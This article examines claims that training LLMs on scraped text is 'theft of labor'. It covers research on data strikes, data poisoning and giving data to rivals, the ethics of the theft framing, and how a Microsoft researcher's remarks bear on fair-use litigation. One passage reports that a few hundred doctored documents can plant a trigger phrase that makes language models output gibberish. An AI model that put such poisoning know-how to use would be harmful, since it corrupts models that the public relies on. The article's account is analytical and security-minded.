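Openness is the dimension that causes the most trouble with LLMs. Wikipedia's editors deliberately let anyone reuse their articles, so they can't easily exclude OpenAI. Scraping has put most other writers in a similar position, whether they consent or not. Even when someone withdraws a dataset, other people still have copies.

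Data producers have more bargaining power when their data is hard for a developer to replace. One more English review of a popular film adds almost nothing to an LLM's training data. A group that writes in a language with very little text online has more leverage, but only if the developer wants its model to be good at that language.

The last dimension, livelihood overlap, is whether people produce data for a living. Journalists and many of the programmers whose code trained GitHub Copilot do, but most Wikipedia editors don't. Li and colleagues would often give priority to people whose careers AI might disrupt. Labor law is little help to them, because OpenAI doesn't employ the journalists whose articles it copies.

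The paper suggests that it may be time for data producers to seek "back pay" from companies that profit from their data. It gives no method for calculating the amount and describes the value of a single piece of data as largely guesswork. Where payment isn't practical, data producers could ask for a say in how companies use automation.

Companies also care about how long data stays useful, which the paper calls its shelf life. A traffic app needs new data every few minutes, so drivers could damage it quickly by withholding theirs. A program that recognises cats can use photographs from years ago. Most LLM training text also tends to stay useful for a long time, but news goes out of date quickly.

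### Strikes, poisoning and gifts to competitors

Hecht was the last of five authors on *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper presented in March 2021. It defines data leverage as the power people have because technology depends on data they produce, and it describes three ways to use that power.

In a data strike, people withhold new data or delete what a company already has. They don't necessarily stop using the product. For example, an Amazon customer could keep buying things but stop writing reviews. In data poisoning, people supply misleading data so that a system learns the wrong patterns, for example by playing music they hate while out of the room. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

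The paper rates each tactic by how hard it is to take part, what legal and ethical problems it raises, and how much effect it could have.

| Tactic | Barriers to taking part | Legal and ethical problems | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate; participants often get a worse service | Lower, but deleting old data requires privacy laws | Moderate; a small group has little effect, a large one could have a huge effect |
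| Data poisoning | Higher; may take time and technical skill | Higher; deceptive and possibly illegal | Moderate; a small group could do a lot of damage, but companies look for bad data and remove it |
| Conscious data contribution | Lower; people can keep using the original product | Moderate; one person's data can expose another's | Moderate; a small group can help a lot, with less added by each new person |

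These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, and "moderate" covers a wide range. Chancellor told the University of Minnesota that it was "actually quite easy for people to strike", which is more optimistic than the table. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) begins with a less encouraging case, a woman who spent six miserable weeks trying to manage without the technology giants, which didn't notice. One person leaving is a weak test of collective action, but it shows how much a participant may have to give up.

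Poisoning raises the most serious ethical problem because it can harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A false Wikipedia entry might mislead Google, but it would also mislead Wikipedia's readers. Vincent and colleagues concluded that strikes and poisoning aimed at shared resources like Wikipedia would very likely do more harm than good.

They also saw a problem with simply improving those resources. Volunteers who make Wikipedia better may help the richest companies most, because anyone can use Wikipedia but very few organizations can afford to train a model like GPT-3 on it. Hecht and his co-authors published this argument nearly three years before the Times sued.

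### What happened in the simulated strikes

Hecht's group had first tested data strikes in 2019. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) cites a panel talk that Hecht gave in 2017 among earlier calls for this kind of action, so he was interested in it well before he joined Microsoft. Microsoft's research website has a page for Vincent and colleagues' paper, which in effect advises people on how to organize against companies like Microsoft.

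The researchers used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One dataset had a million ratings from 6,040 people, and another had 20 million from about 138,000. In each simulation, they deleted the ratings of a randomly chosen group of strikers and retrained a standard recommendation program on the rest. The strikers could still use the site but got a generic list of films ranked by average rating. In a simulated boycott, participants also stopped using the site.

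To test the program, the researchers held back some of each person's ratings. If someone had given at least four stars to ten of the held-back films, the program picked ten films from that held-back set and was scored on how many of them the person had liked. With all the data in the smaller set, the program found 77.4 percent of the films people liked. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut this to 53.9 percent, while a strike by the same share cut it only to 76.7 percent.

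The strike removed half the benefit of personalization. The effect looks small because personalization had added only 1.4 percentage points over the generic list. Such small differences can matter a lot commercially. Netflix has valued its personalized recommendations at about $1 billion, according to research the paper cites.

The larger dataset was harder to damage, as the results for a 30 percent strike show.

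| Benefit of personalization lost | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Across all users | 50.2 percent | 37.0 percent |
| Among people not on strike | 25.4 percent | 4.2 percent |

Most of the loss in the larger dataset fell on the strikers. Three in ten users gave up their personalized lists, which would account for roughly 30 of the 37 percentage points. Other users lost little because the remaining ratings contained much the same information. The 4.2 percent figure is more relevant to an LLM, where the strikers' own loss mostly disappears. A writer who keeps an essay out of the training data can still use the chatbot and get the same answers as anyone else.

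Strikes by people with similar tastes sometimes affected others like them more than everyone else. When half the women deleted their ratings, recommendations for the other women lost about four times as much accuracy as recommendations for men. For horror fans, the ratio was about seven. But when half the artists went on strike, recommendations for the remaining artists got slightly better.

The figure of 30 percent was also optimistic. The researchers based it on surveys in which 28 to 35 percent of people had boycotted a company or bought something to support one, but those people weren't all protesting against the same company. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* calculated that 30 percent of Netflix's subscribers was about 55 million people, and it seems unlikely that so many would delete their viewing history.

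### Why a small rival gains more than a large company loses

The first examples a model learns from usually help it much more than later ones. Suppose a model makes 10 percent fewer errors each time its training data doubles. If a large company loses a tenth of its data, its model will make only about 1.6 percent more errors. But if a rival with a hundredth as much data receives that tenth, the rival will have eleven times as much data as before, and its model will make about 31 percent fewer errors.

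Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, tested this on four tasks. They predicted film ratings using 10 million MovieLens ratings, and Pinterest users' image choices using 1.5 million past choices. They also sorted images into ten categories, using 50,000 training images, and picked out abusive messages from 160,000 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. In each simulation, a small company received the data of some users, or part of the dataset where users weren't identified, and competed with a large company that had all the data.

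They measured how far the small company had caught up:

(small company's score − baseline score) ÷ (large company's score − baseline score)

The baseline is the performance a company could get with very little data or a crude method. If the baseline is 50 percent accuracy, the large company gets 100 percent, and the small one gets 70 percent, then the small company has closed 20 points of the 50-point gap between the baseline and the large company, or 40 percent.

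| Task | Share needed to close half the gap | 80 percent of the gap | 90 percent of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest choices | 5 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Film ratings | 5 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Sorting images | 5 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| Abusive comments | 5 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |

Deleting the same data from the large company added little. Even with 30 percent taking part, the strike closed at most another 5 percent of the gap. This is good evidence that, at least for these tasks, giving data to a rival is more effective than a strike of the same size.

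The simulations don't show that the large company would change its behaviour, because they leave out advertising, habit, and the difficulty of switching. For films and Pinterest, the good results also apply only to people who have given the small company their data. Newcomers would get generic recommendations until they shared theirs, which makes it harder for the small company to grow.

### Which ideas did he publish before his internal warnings?

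Before the "doom loop" passage, Hecht had published on data strikes in 2019, on data leverage and conscious data contribution in 2021, and on the six dimensions in June 2023. If he wrote the passage, he had by then spent more than four years telling the public how to pressure technology companies.

The two remarks about theft are harder to date. If he wrote them in 2022 or 2023, they came after the work on strikes and leverage, but possibly before the proposal for "back pay". The published evidence doesn't show whether he used the stronger language at Microsoft before or after he put a milder version in a paper. In print, he and his coauthors wrote of data labor that "subsidizes" technology companies, which makes a similar economic point without accusing anyone of a crime.

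His published work and the internal documents also have different audiences. The papers explain how users, activists and lawmakers can gain power over companies, while the "doom loop" passage is a warning to a company that it is harming itself. The published extracts don't show him urging anyone at Microsoft to support a data strike.

### Would it work against an LLM?

The simulations don't include a model like ChatGPT. Vincent and Hecht said that GPT-3 might always be too expensive to study with their method, which involved training 70 models for each task. Applying their results to LLMs therefore takes some guesswork, and most of the differences between LLMs and the models they studied make a strike harder.

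One difference is that developers keep the text they have already copied. European privacy law gives people a right to have personal data deleted in some circumstances, but that doesn't cover everything a person has written. A company could also delete the text but keep the model trained on it, which Vincent and colleagues call "data laundering". They found one encouraging precedent in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them.

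The number of writers is a bigger obstacle. If a million people withdrew their text from a collection written by a billion people, and they had all written about the same amount, the developer would lose 0.1 percent of the text. On the assumption used above, the model's errors would rise by about 0.015 percent, which nobody would notice. Organizing a million people is also hard.

Fan and colleagues came close to simulating a strike against an LLM when they trained small models without the websites that block AI crawlers. The models did worse only in specialised fields, which fits the MovieLens results fairly well. A strike by a random mixture of websites is unlikely to achieve much, but one by most of the world's medical publishers might.

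Giving text to a rival isn't an easy alternative. The rival can usually scrape the same public pages, so contributors have to offer something that isn't on the open web, such as private archives or conversations. Even then, a small company needs a lot of computing power to train a competitive general model. The tactic makes more sense for a specialised system, where a few thousand good legal or medical documents could make a big difference.

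Poisoning may be less sensitive to size. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred doctored documents could cause a narrow fault in language models of quite different sizes. This is more a security problem than a bargaining tool, since the fault they tested only made a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. People who poison a public model also can't choose which users it harms.

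### What data producers have done since

Users had protested together long before ChatGPT. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 user strike against the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit over an employee's dismissal. In June 2023, the month Li and colleagues presented their six dimensions, thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily to protest new charges for software that connects to the site. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and most communities soon reopened.

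A protest on Stack Overflow was closer to what Hecht's group had in mind. When the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their own answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of those users, which showed that programmers who had written the material for free had very little power to withdraw it.

Hollywood's unionized writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI in scriptwriting, but their contract left the dispute over training on existing scripts unresolved. A loose group of forum users has little chance of settling that dispute if a union that could shut down production didn't.

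Website owners have more control, because they can block crawlers. Traditionally, they use a file called robots.txt to list what crawlers should avoid, but crawlers can ignore it. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within about a year, such restrictions had spread to around 5 percent of the text in one widely used training collection, and 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page they collect.

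Blocking like this is a data strike that website owners can carry out without persuading millions of individuals to join. It can deprive a chatbot of today's news, which gives publishers an advantage because news goes out of date quickly. It also moves the decision from writers to owners, since a freelance journalist can't make a newspaper block a crawler and has no guarantee of a share if the newspaper sells access.

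Collective licensing could make selling access easier. In September 2025, internet companies and publishers including Reddit and Yahoo backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site state its terms for AI use in a form crawlers can read. An associated non-profit aims to negotiate for many sites at once, much as music societies do for songwriters. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it was developing a collective licence for AI training. These schemes address the coordination problem directly, but they work only if developers agree to pay or courts make them.

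A class action avoids much of this problem, because a few people can sue on behalf of everyone in their position. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit by authors. That settlement is the closest thing so far to the "back pay" that Hecht and his coauthors suggested. However, it was over pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use.

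Vincent and Li have moved towards bargaining. In a 2025 paper with Matthew Prewitt, they argued that journalists, researchers and other producers of information need to be able to negotiate collectively with AI companies. Hecht was not an author. US competition law is one obstacle because it can treat independent publishers who agree on a price as a cartel, even when they are selling to a much larger company. Generative AI has led to more calls for collective action, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, which describes research on how workers can coordinate against the algorithms that manage them.

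In January 2026, the foundation that runs Wikipedia named Microsoft among the companies paying for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that supplies Wikipedia's articles in a fast and convenient form. Anyone can still copy the articles for free, so Microsoft is paying for reliable delivery rather than permission. The money supports the site, but the editors who wrote the articles remain unpaid.

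## Is "theft of labor" an accurate description?

"Theft of labor" is a defensible moral description of how AI developers used the work of some professional writers and artists. For most other people whose text is in the training data, "unpaid use" would be more accurate. "Largest in human history" is almost certainly wrong if it refers to hours of work, because slavery took far more. The phrase is more plausible if it refers to the number of people affected.

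"Theft of labor" is a moral and economic judgement, which can differ from the legal one. In a Yale Law Journal Forum essay, Mantegna warns that the conflict between artists and AI users has led people to treat "unethical" and "illegal" as the same thing. A company can treat writers badly without breaking any law, and copyright infringement doesn't always do much harm.

### What kind of theft would it be?

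Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024) is the most careful defence of the idea, though it is about image generators. Goetze, a philosopher at Cornell University, examined what artists mean when they accuse the makers of these generators of stealing, and found that they use the word for several different accusations.

An open letter from artists, journalists and academics used the phrase "the greatest art heist in history", and the artist Molly Crabapple repeated it on *60 Minutes* (Bonner, 2026, *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI*). Goetze considers the phrase obviously false if taken literally, since the artists still have their pictures.

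Others talk about plagiarism, or taking credit for someone else's work. Generators do occasionally produce a near copy of a training image, and users can ask for pictures in a particular artist's style. Users of the generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a request produced good fantasy scenes, and he says interest in his commissioned work has since fallen. But near copies are uncommon, and human artists also learn by imitating people they admire. Goetze therefore doesn't think plagiarism can show that every use of a generator is theft.

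Goetze concludes that the protesters mainly mean labor theft, in which someone takes the product of another person's work and gives nothing back. The term is close to Hecht's phrase. Labor theft differs from Karl Marx's complaint that employers pay workers less than their work is worth, because the AI developers never hired the artists. One artist compared the developers to people who build robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. Goetze extends the argument to ChatGPT and Copilot.

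Goetze uses the 17th-century philosopher John Locke's account of property to explain why this would be wrong. In Locke's view, people own themselves and therefore their labor, and when they apply that labor to materials anyone may use, they own the result. A farmer does this with unclaimed land, and a writer does it with words, ideas and old stories. By this reasoning, a developer who takes the finished writing has no right to build a model from it, just as a thief has no right to bake a cake with stolen grain.

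The argument that labor creates ownership is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. Goetze mentions this criticism but sets it aside. Even if a writer owns her essay, Locke's argument doesn't establish what that ownership covers. It should prevent other people from selling the essay but not from learning from it, and the dispute is largely about whether AI training is more like selling or learning.

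### The case for the phrase

Hecht's remarks and the publishers' complaints suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Developers took people's work without asking.
2. They used it for a purpose its makers hadn't intended.
3. They didn't pay.
4. They turned it into products that compete with the makers.

If all of this is true, the developers profited from people's work without their permission and at their expense. Many people would call that theft, or something close to it.

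The developers clearly didn't ask most people for permission. According to PPC Land, OpenAI argues that it announced its browsing agent in March 2023 and that publishers could have refused it with two lines in their robots.txt files. That is a fair reply about browsing, when ChatGPT looks up a page to answer a question, but it doesn't apply to the training of GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished by then. Writers who don't control the website their work appears on also can't use robots.txt to refuse.

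Hecht's remark that almost no one intended their content for this use supports the premise about purpose. A 2023 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, argues further that people who didn't know anyone might train generative AI on their work couldn't have agreed to it, even tacitly. This argument is very convincing when applied to a blog post from 2009, but less so for more recent work. Anyone who publishes an essay on the open web in 2026 can guess that a developer will copy it, though they may still object.

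The premise about payment is also mostly true. Kandpal and Raffel knew of no payment to the people who wrote the web text in the collections they studied, and the licence fees that Microsoft and others have paid went mainly to publishers.

The claim about competition is true of far fewer people. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the companies of using its journalism to build "substitutive products without permission or payment", and a news summary can replace a visit to a news site. An illustrator can lose a commission to an image generator. But someone who reviewed a hotel in 2011 wasn't selling hotel reviews and has lost no customers. The full argument therefore fits journalists, illustrators and some programmers much better than the millions of people in Hecht's forecast. For most of those people, only the premises about consent, purpose and payment hold.

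Competition is also slightly odd to include in an accusation of theft. If a developer trained an image generator entirely on pictures it had bought at a fair price, illustrators could lose just as much work. Goetze accepts something like this, arguing that the unfair distribution of opportunities would persist even if artists got royalties. Paying for something normally resolves a complaint that you stole it. If artists would still have a serious complaint after being paid, part of that complaint is about automation, which "theft" is the wrong word for.

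### The original is still there

A publisher still has its article after a developer copies it, whereas the owner of a stolen bicycle can no longer ride it. Bonner begins his defence of artists who use AI with this difference, treating theft as a legal term about taking property. *Kinds of stealing* (2025), a post on Seth's Blog by the marketing writer Seth Godin, adds that using one word for every kind of borrowing makes the word almost meaningless. The publishers themselves use "theft" loosely. The Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) also applies the phrase "theft of newspapers' content" to what happened to local papers as the internet developed.

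Goetze answers that theft doesn't have to deprive anyone of anything and only requires using a thing without the consent of the person with a claim to it. That definition seems too broad, since it would make you a thief for borrowing your neighbour's ladder for ten minutes without asking. A better answer is that copying can cost the maker money even though the maker still has the original. For example, a publisher that loses visits to a chatbot loses advertising income.

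A second article from the Prindle Institute (2025) suggests that artists more often have a free-rider complaint: developers benefit from their work without contributing to its cost. Free-riding is probably the best name for what happened to most people, because it describes a real unfairness without requiring anyone to have lost their property.

Calling training theft can also be inconsistent with defending piracy. A reader of Masley's blog who makes and sells copyrighted work for a living complained of hearing for twenty years that piracy was fine, then hearing the same people call AI art an intolerable theft. Anyone who defends downloading a film because the studio still has it can't also call training theft just because it involves copying. They could fairly reply that a teenager who watches a pirated film isn't selling a competing one. But that argument is about competition and profit,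 and many people who posted text online can't make it.

### Someone already paid for it, or the writer gave it away

A Times reporter gets a salary for writing an article, and the newspaper usually owns the copyright, so it is hard to say that OpenAI stole the reporter's labor. The Daily News complaint accuses the companies of taking "the work product of reporters, journalists, editorial writers, editors and others", but any damages would go to the newspapers, which would not have to share them with those people. For salaried work, the Times's accusation of free-riding on its "massive investment" in journalism is more accurate than Hecht's phrase.

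The reporter is still affected, because next year's salary depends on what the newspaper earns, and a paper that loses readers to a chatbot may employ fewer reporters. Freelancers who kept their copyright have a stronger complaint, because they still had the rights to sell.

People wrote much of the web's text for free, and some deliberately allowed others to reuse it. Wikipedia's licence permits even commercial reuse, as long as the user gives credit and shares any adapted version on the same terms. Editors could reasonably complain that a chatbot gives them no credit, but they would have trouble arguing that its developer stole the articles.

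But a writer who lets people read a poem for free hasn't necessarily agreed to other uses of it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists who resist generative AI, found that most of them earned nothing from their art. They still thought the technology made it easier to exploit artistic workers, and often worried about its effect on other artists. The study can't show what artists in general think, because the researchers interviewed people who had already rejected AI, but it does show that someone can work for nothing and still care who profits from the result.

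Goetze compares this to posting personal details on Facebook. People shared them to keep in touch with friends, and the company used them to target advertising. In both cases, a company used what people had shared in a way they hadn't expected. The comparison is good, but most people call what Facebook did an invasion of privacy or a breach of trust rather than theft.

### Each person's share is tiny

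The Prindle Institute article says that one image has an "infinitesimal impact" on a model trained on entire libraries of content. Masley's reader guessed that their own work might be one ten-millionth of the training data. Nobody seems to lose much when their work is such a small part of the training data.

A contribution of one ten-millionth of the training data isn't always negligible. If a developer divided $1 billion among everyone in its training data in proportion to their contributions, a person with that share would get $100. Someone who wrote 10,000 words of forum posts, out of a collection of 11 trillion words, would get about 90 cents. That is too little to be worth the cost of sending, which is a good practical reason not to pay people individually.

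The small size of each person's share isn't a good moral reason to pay nobody. A bank clerk who took one cent from each of a billion accounts would have stolen $10 million, although no customer would miss the cent. But the comparison assumes that each person is owed the cent, as a bank customer is. Whether a forum user is owed anything for training depends on the other arguments. The small size of the shares is therefore a reason not to call the harm to any one person serious, but it is very weak evidence about whether the developers did something wrong.

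### People also learn by reading

OpenAI and Microsoft compare training to a student reading books, as TechSpot notes. Kandpal and Raffel give a better version of the comparison, though they want developers to pay. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's software much faster, and gets a promotion. She doesn't owe the blogger part of her raise. The comparison implies that a developer whose model learns from the same post doesn't owe the blogger anything either.

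Goetze takes this seriously because Locke's argument seems to lead to an absurd result. Artists constantly draw on each other's work, so if using someone's work without permission is theft, nearly all art is theft. If it isn't, AI art isn't theft either.

Goetze distinguishes AI training from human learning by appealing to what artists expect. Artists who show their work know that other artists will learn from it, and generally approve. They had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion. Goetze also points to speed and scale. A human artist studies a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and can produce pictures fast enough to crowd out the artists whose work it was trained on.

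The argument from scale is the better of the two. The engineer can fill only one job and may later write a useful post herself, while a model can answer the same question for everyone who would have visited the blog. The problem with relying on expectations is that they change. If developers keep copying the web for another twenty years, everyone will expect it, but that alone shouldn't make it fair.

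But scale doesn't turn an innocent act into theft. If a brilliant teacher read every book on a subject and then taught it so well that nobody bought the books, the authors would be worse off, but the teacher wouldn't have stolen anything. This is probably the best objection to the word "theft", at least for text that anyone could read for free. It doesn't excuse using pirated books or getting around a paywall, because a student who downloads a stolen textbook has avoided paying for it, however much she learns.

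Some people would solve the problem with a separate "learning right", which would let authors allow people to view a work but not to train AI on it. giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, opposes the idea and notes that anyone who can view a work can also train on it. That makes such a right hard to enforce but doesn't rule it out. Anyone who can read a book can also photocopy it, yet authors still have rights over copies.

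### The public gains

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI's core defence is that courts have long allowed copying that leads to new and different products. OpenAI's page about the Times case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists a blog post of 30 October 2026 titled "Fair use benefits everyone". Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has also filed a brief supporting the company, and notes that the Trump administration has tied its economic and security goals to building AI infrastructure.

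The benefits are real, although they probably don't reach everyone, since some of the writers are losing work. But a public benefit doesn't determine who should pay for it. A government that takes a farmer's field to build a road normally compensates the farmer, even if the road is an excellent idea.

Paying for training data could make AI worse or less competitive. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to have ten organizations' training data written from scratch at very low wages, and compared that with each organization's annual revenue. The cost was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of the ten, and more than all of it for three, though AI revenue has grown a lot since they published this in April 2025. If developers had to pay in advance for every text, only the richest could afford to. The researchers suggest royalties instead, so that developers would pay more only if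 their models made money.

In *Class-Action Lawsuit for Scraping Data without Permission*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2023) wanted training to be a protected use of public data, but also wanted people to be compensated for their ability to produce language. These wishes are compatible. Many European countries let people make private copies of music and films, and pay the artists through a small levy on copying equipment. If governments did something similar for AI, developers could train without permission, and the accusation of theft would be much weaker.

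### Was it the largest?

The word "largest" needs something to count. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it starts with hours of writing.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 model in 2024. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 11.25 trillion words. If people wrote them at 500 words an hour, the writing took 22.5 billion hours. At $20 an hour, their work would be worth $450 billion.

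These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. At Kandpal and Raffel's speed of 1,800 words an hour and wage of $3.85, the same text would take 6.25 billion hours and cost $24 billion. That is almost certainly too low, because the same method gives a cost of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. At the *Britannica*'s real cost of about 80 cents a word, the text would be worth $9 trillion. That is surely far too high, because the web is full of duplicate pages, advertisements and one-line comments.

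These hours can be compared with those worked by enslaved people in the United States, of whom the 1860 census counted about 3.95 million. The economic historian Robert Fogel, in *Without Consent or Contract* (1989), put their working year at about 2,800 hours. If two-thirds of them worked and the rest were too young, too old or too ill, they would have worked 7.4 billion hours that year, about a third of the total for the training text.

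One model's training data represents roughly as much work as three years of American slavery at its peak. That is a lot, but the comparison is lopsided because people wrote the text over decades. Under the same assumptions, census figures from 1790 to 1860 imply a total of about 255 billion hours of enslaved labor, excluding the colonial period, the Caribbean and Brazil.

Forced labor today may also be larger. The United Nations' International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. If they each worked 2,000 hours, which is a guess, they worked 55 billion hours in that year alone.

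| Work counted | Hours |
|---|---|
| 300 billion words of text, at 500 words an hour | 0.6 billion |
| 11.25 trillion words of text, at 1,800 words an hour | 6.25 billion |
| Slavery in the United States, 1860 only | 7.4 billion |
| 11.25 trillion words of text, at 500 words an hour | 22.5 billion |
| Forced labor worldwide, 2021 only | 55 billion |
| Slavery in the United States, 1790 to 1860 | 255 billion |

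The 300 billion words in the first row come from the lawsuit that Schneier discussed, which accused OpenAI of scraping that many from the internet. If Hecht was writing in 2022 or 2023, he may have had a collection closer to that size in mind. Writing that many words would have taken about as many hours as enslaved people in the United States worked in one month of 1860.

Counting people gives a different result. Nobody knows how many people wrote the text in a large training collection, but hundreds of millions is plausible and a billion is possible. Slave traders took about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic, and many more people were born into slavery. AI training may well have used the work of more people than any single system of forced labor did. But a headcount treats someone with three old forum posts in the data as equal to someone enslaved for life, so it is a poor measure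 of how much labor was taken.

Coercion matters more than either number. Enslavers took people's time by violence and stopped them from leaving. A blogger chose to spend an afternoon writing, for her own reasons, years before a developer copied what she wrote. The developer benefited from those hours but didn't take them from her. If "theft of labor" means forcing people to work, AI training isn't theft of labor, let alone the largest.

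### What Hecht's research adds

Hecht's published work supports the word "labor" well. His study of Reddit's moderators showed that volunteers do work the company would otherwise have to pay for. His experiments with Wikipedia and Google showed that Google, a very profitable product, relies on Wikipedia's unpaid writers while sending them fewer readers. His later work on data labor explained how people can lose track of what companies do with things they wrote long ago. All of this fits the premises about purpose and payment, and some of it fits the one about competition.

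Hecht's research gives much less support to "theft". Wikipedia's editors chose a licence that allows reuse, and Reddit's moderators know they are unpaid. The people in his best studies had therefore agreed to at least part of the arrangement. "Subsidizes", the word he and his coauthors used in print, matches their evidence better.

The studies don't support "largest" either. The Reddit study estimated 170,090 hours of work a year, and the illustration above involves more than 130,000 times as many hours. Hecht doesn't seem to have published an estimate of the hours behind an LLM's training data, or compared those hours with any historical case of unpaid work. Constantin puts "perhaps" before the phrase, and Hecht was right to hedge if the word was his.

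His research suggests one way the claim could be literally true. He and his colleagues defined data labor so broadly that it includes clicking on a search result. If five billion people each spent an hour a day on activities like that, they would do about 1.8 trillion hours of data labor a year, seven times the total for American slavery from 1790 to 1860. Hecht may have meant labor in this sense, though that is a guess. That definition would support "largest", but it would make "theft" much harder to defend, because hardly anyone who clicks on a link feels that someone has stolen their work.

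## What do his words count for in court?

Judge Stein can probably treat Hecht's remarks as evidence against Microsoft, but they are unlikely to settle whether training on news articles was fair use. Copyright law doesn't protect labor as such, and a judge doesn't need a computer scientist's opinion on what fair use means. Hecht's warnings about publishers losing income help the plaintiffs more than his phrases about theft do, because harm to the market for the original work is one of the four fair use factors. The phrases about theft could matter more to a jury, especially if it has to set damages.

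### Can the publishers use his remarks?

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. But under Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it while employed there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job.

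Hecht was working at Microsoft when he wrote the remarks, so the company could only argue that they fell outside the scope of his job. Under the rule, he didn't need authority to speak for Microsoft, so the company's reply that he was giving one employee's view doesn't keep his words out. In some cases the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has looked for signs that the speaker advised on the decision in question or took a significant part in it. Microsoft could say that Hecht did neither, because he had no control over which texts anyone collected. But his team builds AI products, and if he wrote the "doom loop" passage about "our AI content strategy", he was apparently giving advice on this subject. His remarks about creators and suppliers probably pass the test. The remark about fair use is less likely to pass, since Microsoft doesn't employ applied scientists to advise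 it on copyright.

The rule allows a statement to be used only against the speaker's own employer. Hecht never worked for OpenAI, so the publishers can't use it to offer his words against OpenAI, even if he was writing about OpenAI's scraping. Under the same rule, Turley's memos count against OpenAI but not Microsoft. A judge has to make this distinction, which is missing from headlines about what AI executives admitted.

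A trial would also clear up some doubts about his wording. Under Rule 106, a party can insist that the jury see the rest of a document when an extract would be misleading. If the full "largest theft of labor" sentence is a question or a prediction, Microsoft's lawyers will want to read it to the jury.

They could also ask Stein to exclude the phrase under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In 2013 a federal judge in Florida told Hollywood studios not to use words like "theft" and "stealing" at their trial against the file-hosting site Hotfile. Microsoft's request would be harder to win, because that order restrained the studios' own rhetoric, while Microsoft would be trying to exclude something its own research director wrote.

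### His opinion on fair use

In a passage that Wilkins quotes, the publishers' lawyers argue that the internal statements "eviscerate" the fair use defence, citing Hecht's remark about making a "complete mockery" of the idea. This is probably the least useful of his remarks in court, because his view of fair use carries little legal weight. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a jury can decide disputed facts, but that judges ultimately decide whether those facts amount to fair use, as a question of law. The Second Circuit doesn't even let expert witnesses tell a jury what the law is.

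He is much more useful on facts. When he wrote that creators weren't paid and that AI products threatened their income, he was writing about subjects he had studied for years.

### The four factors

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose. OpenAI argues that journalists write for human readers, while it used their articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its own motion, calling LLM training "new and different", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

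Hecht wrote that almost no one intended their content for this use. This could help the defendants, even though it sounds bad for Microsoft morally, because a use that no writer had in mind is more likely to have a new purpose. The publishers would do better to rely on Turley's description of the products as "largely substitutive", because a product that replaces an article serves much the same purpose as the article.

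The second factor is the nature of the work, and Hecht's remarks are irrelevant to it. The law protects novels more strongly than factual reporting. OpenAI's examples of works with little or no protection include a list of sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. It chose these examples to make the publishers look greedy, and an investigative feature has much more original expression than a list of scores.

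The third factor is how much the defendant copied. Hecht's phrase about "hoovering up" all of people's work suggests that everything was copied, but OpenAI's defence doesn't rely on having copied less. It argues that copying whole articles was reasonable because training requires them and ChatGPT is designed not to show them to users.

The documents could make a real difference on the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work. Microsoft told the court that there was "no evidence of market substitution", but someone at Microsoft, probably Hecht, had written that its products threatened the economic foundations of their suppliers. A judge deciding this factor must also consider potential harm, including what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and the "doom loop" passage is a prediction about almost exactly that.

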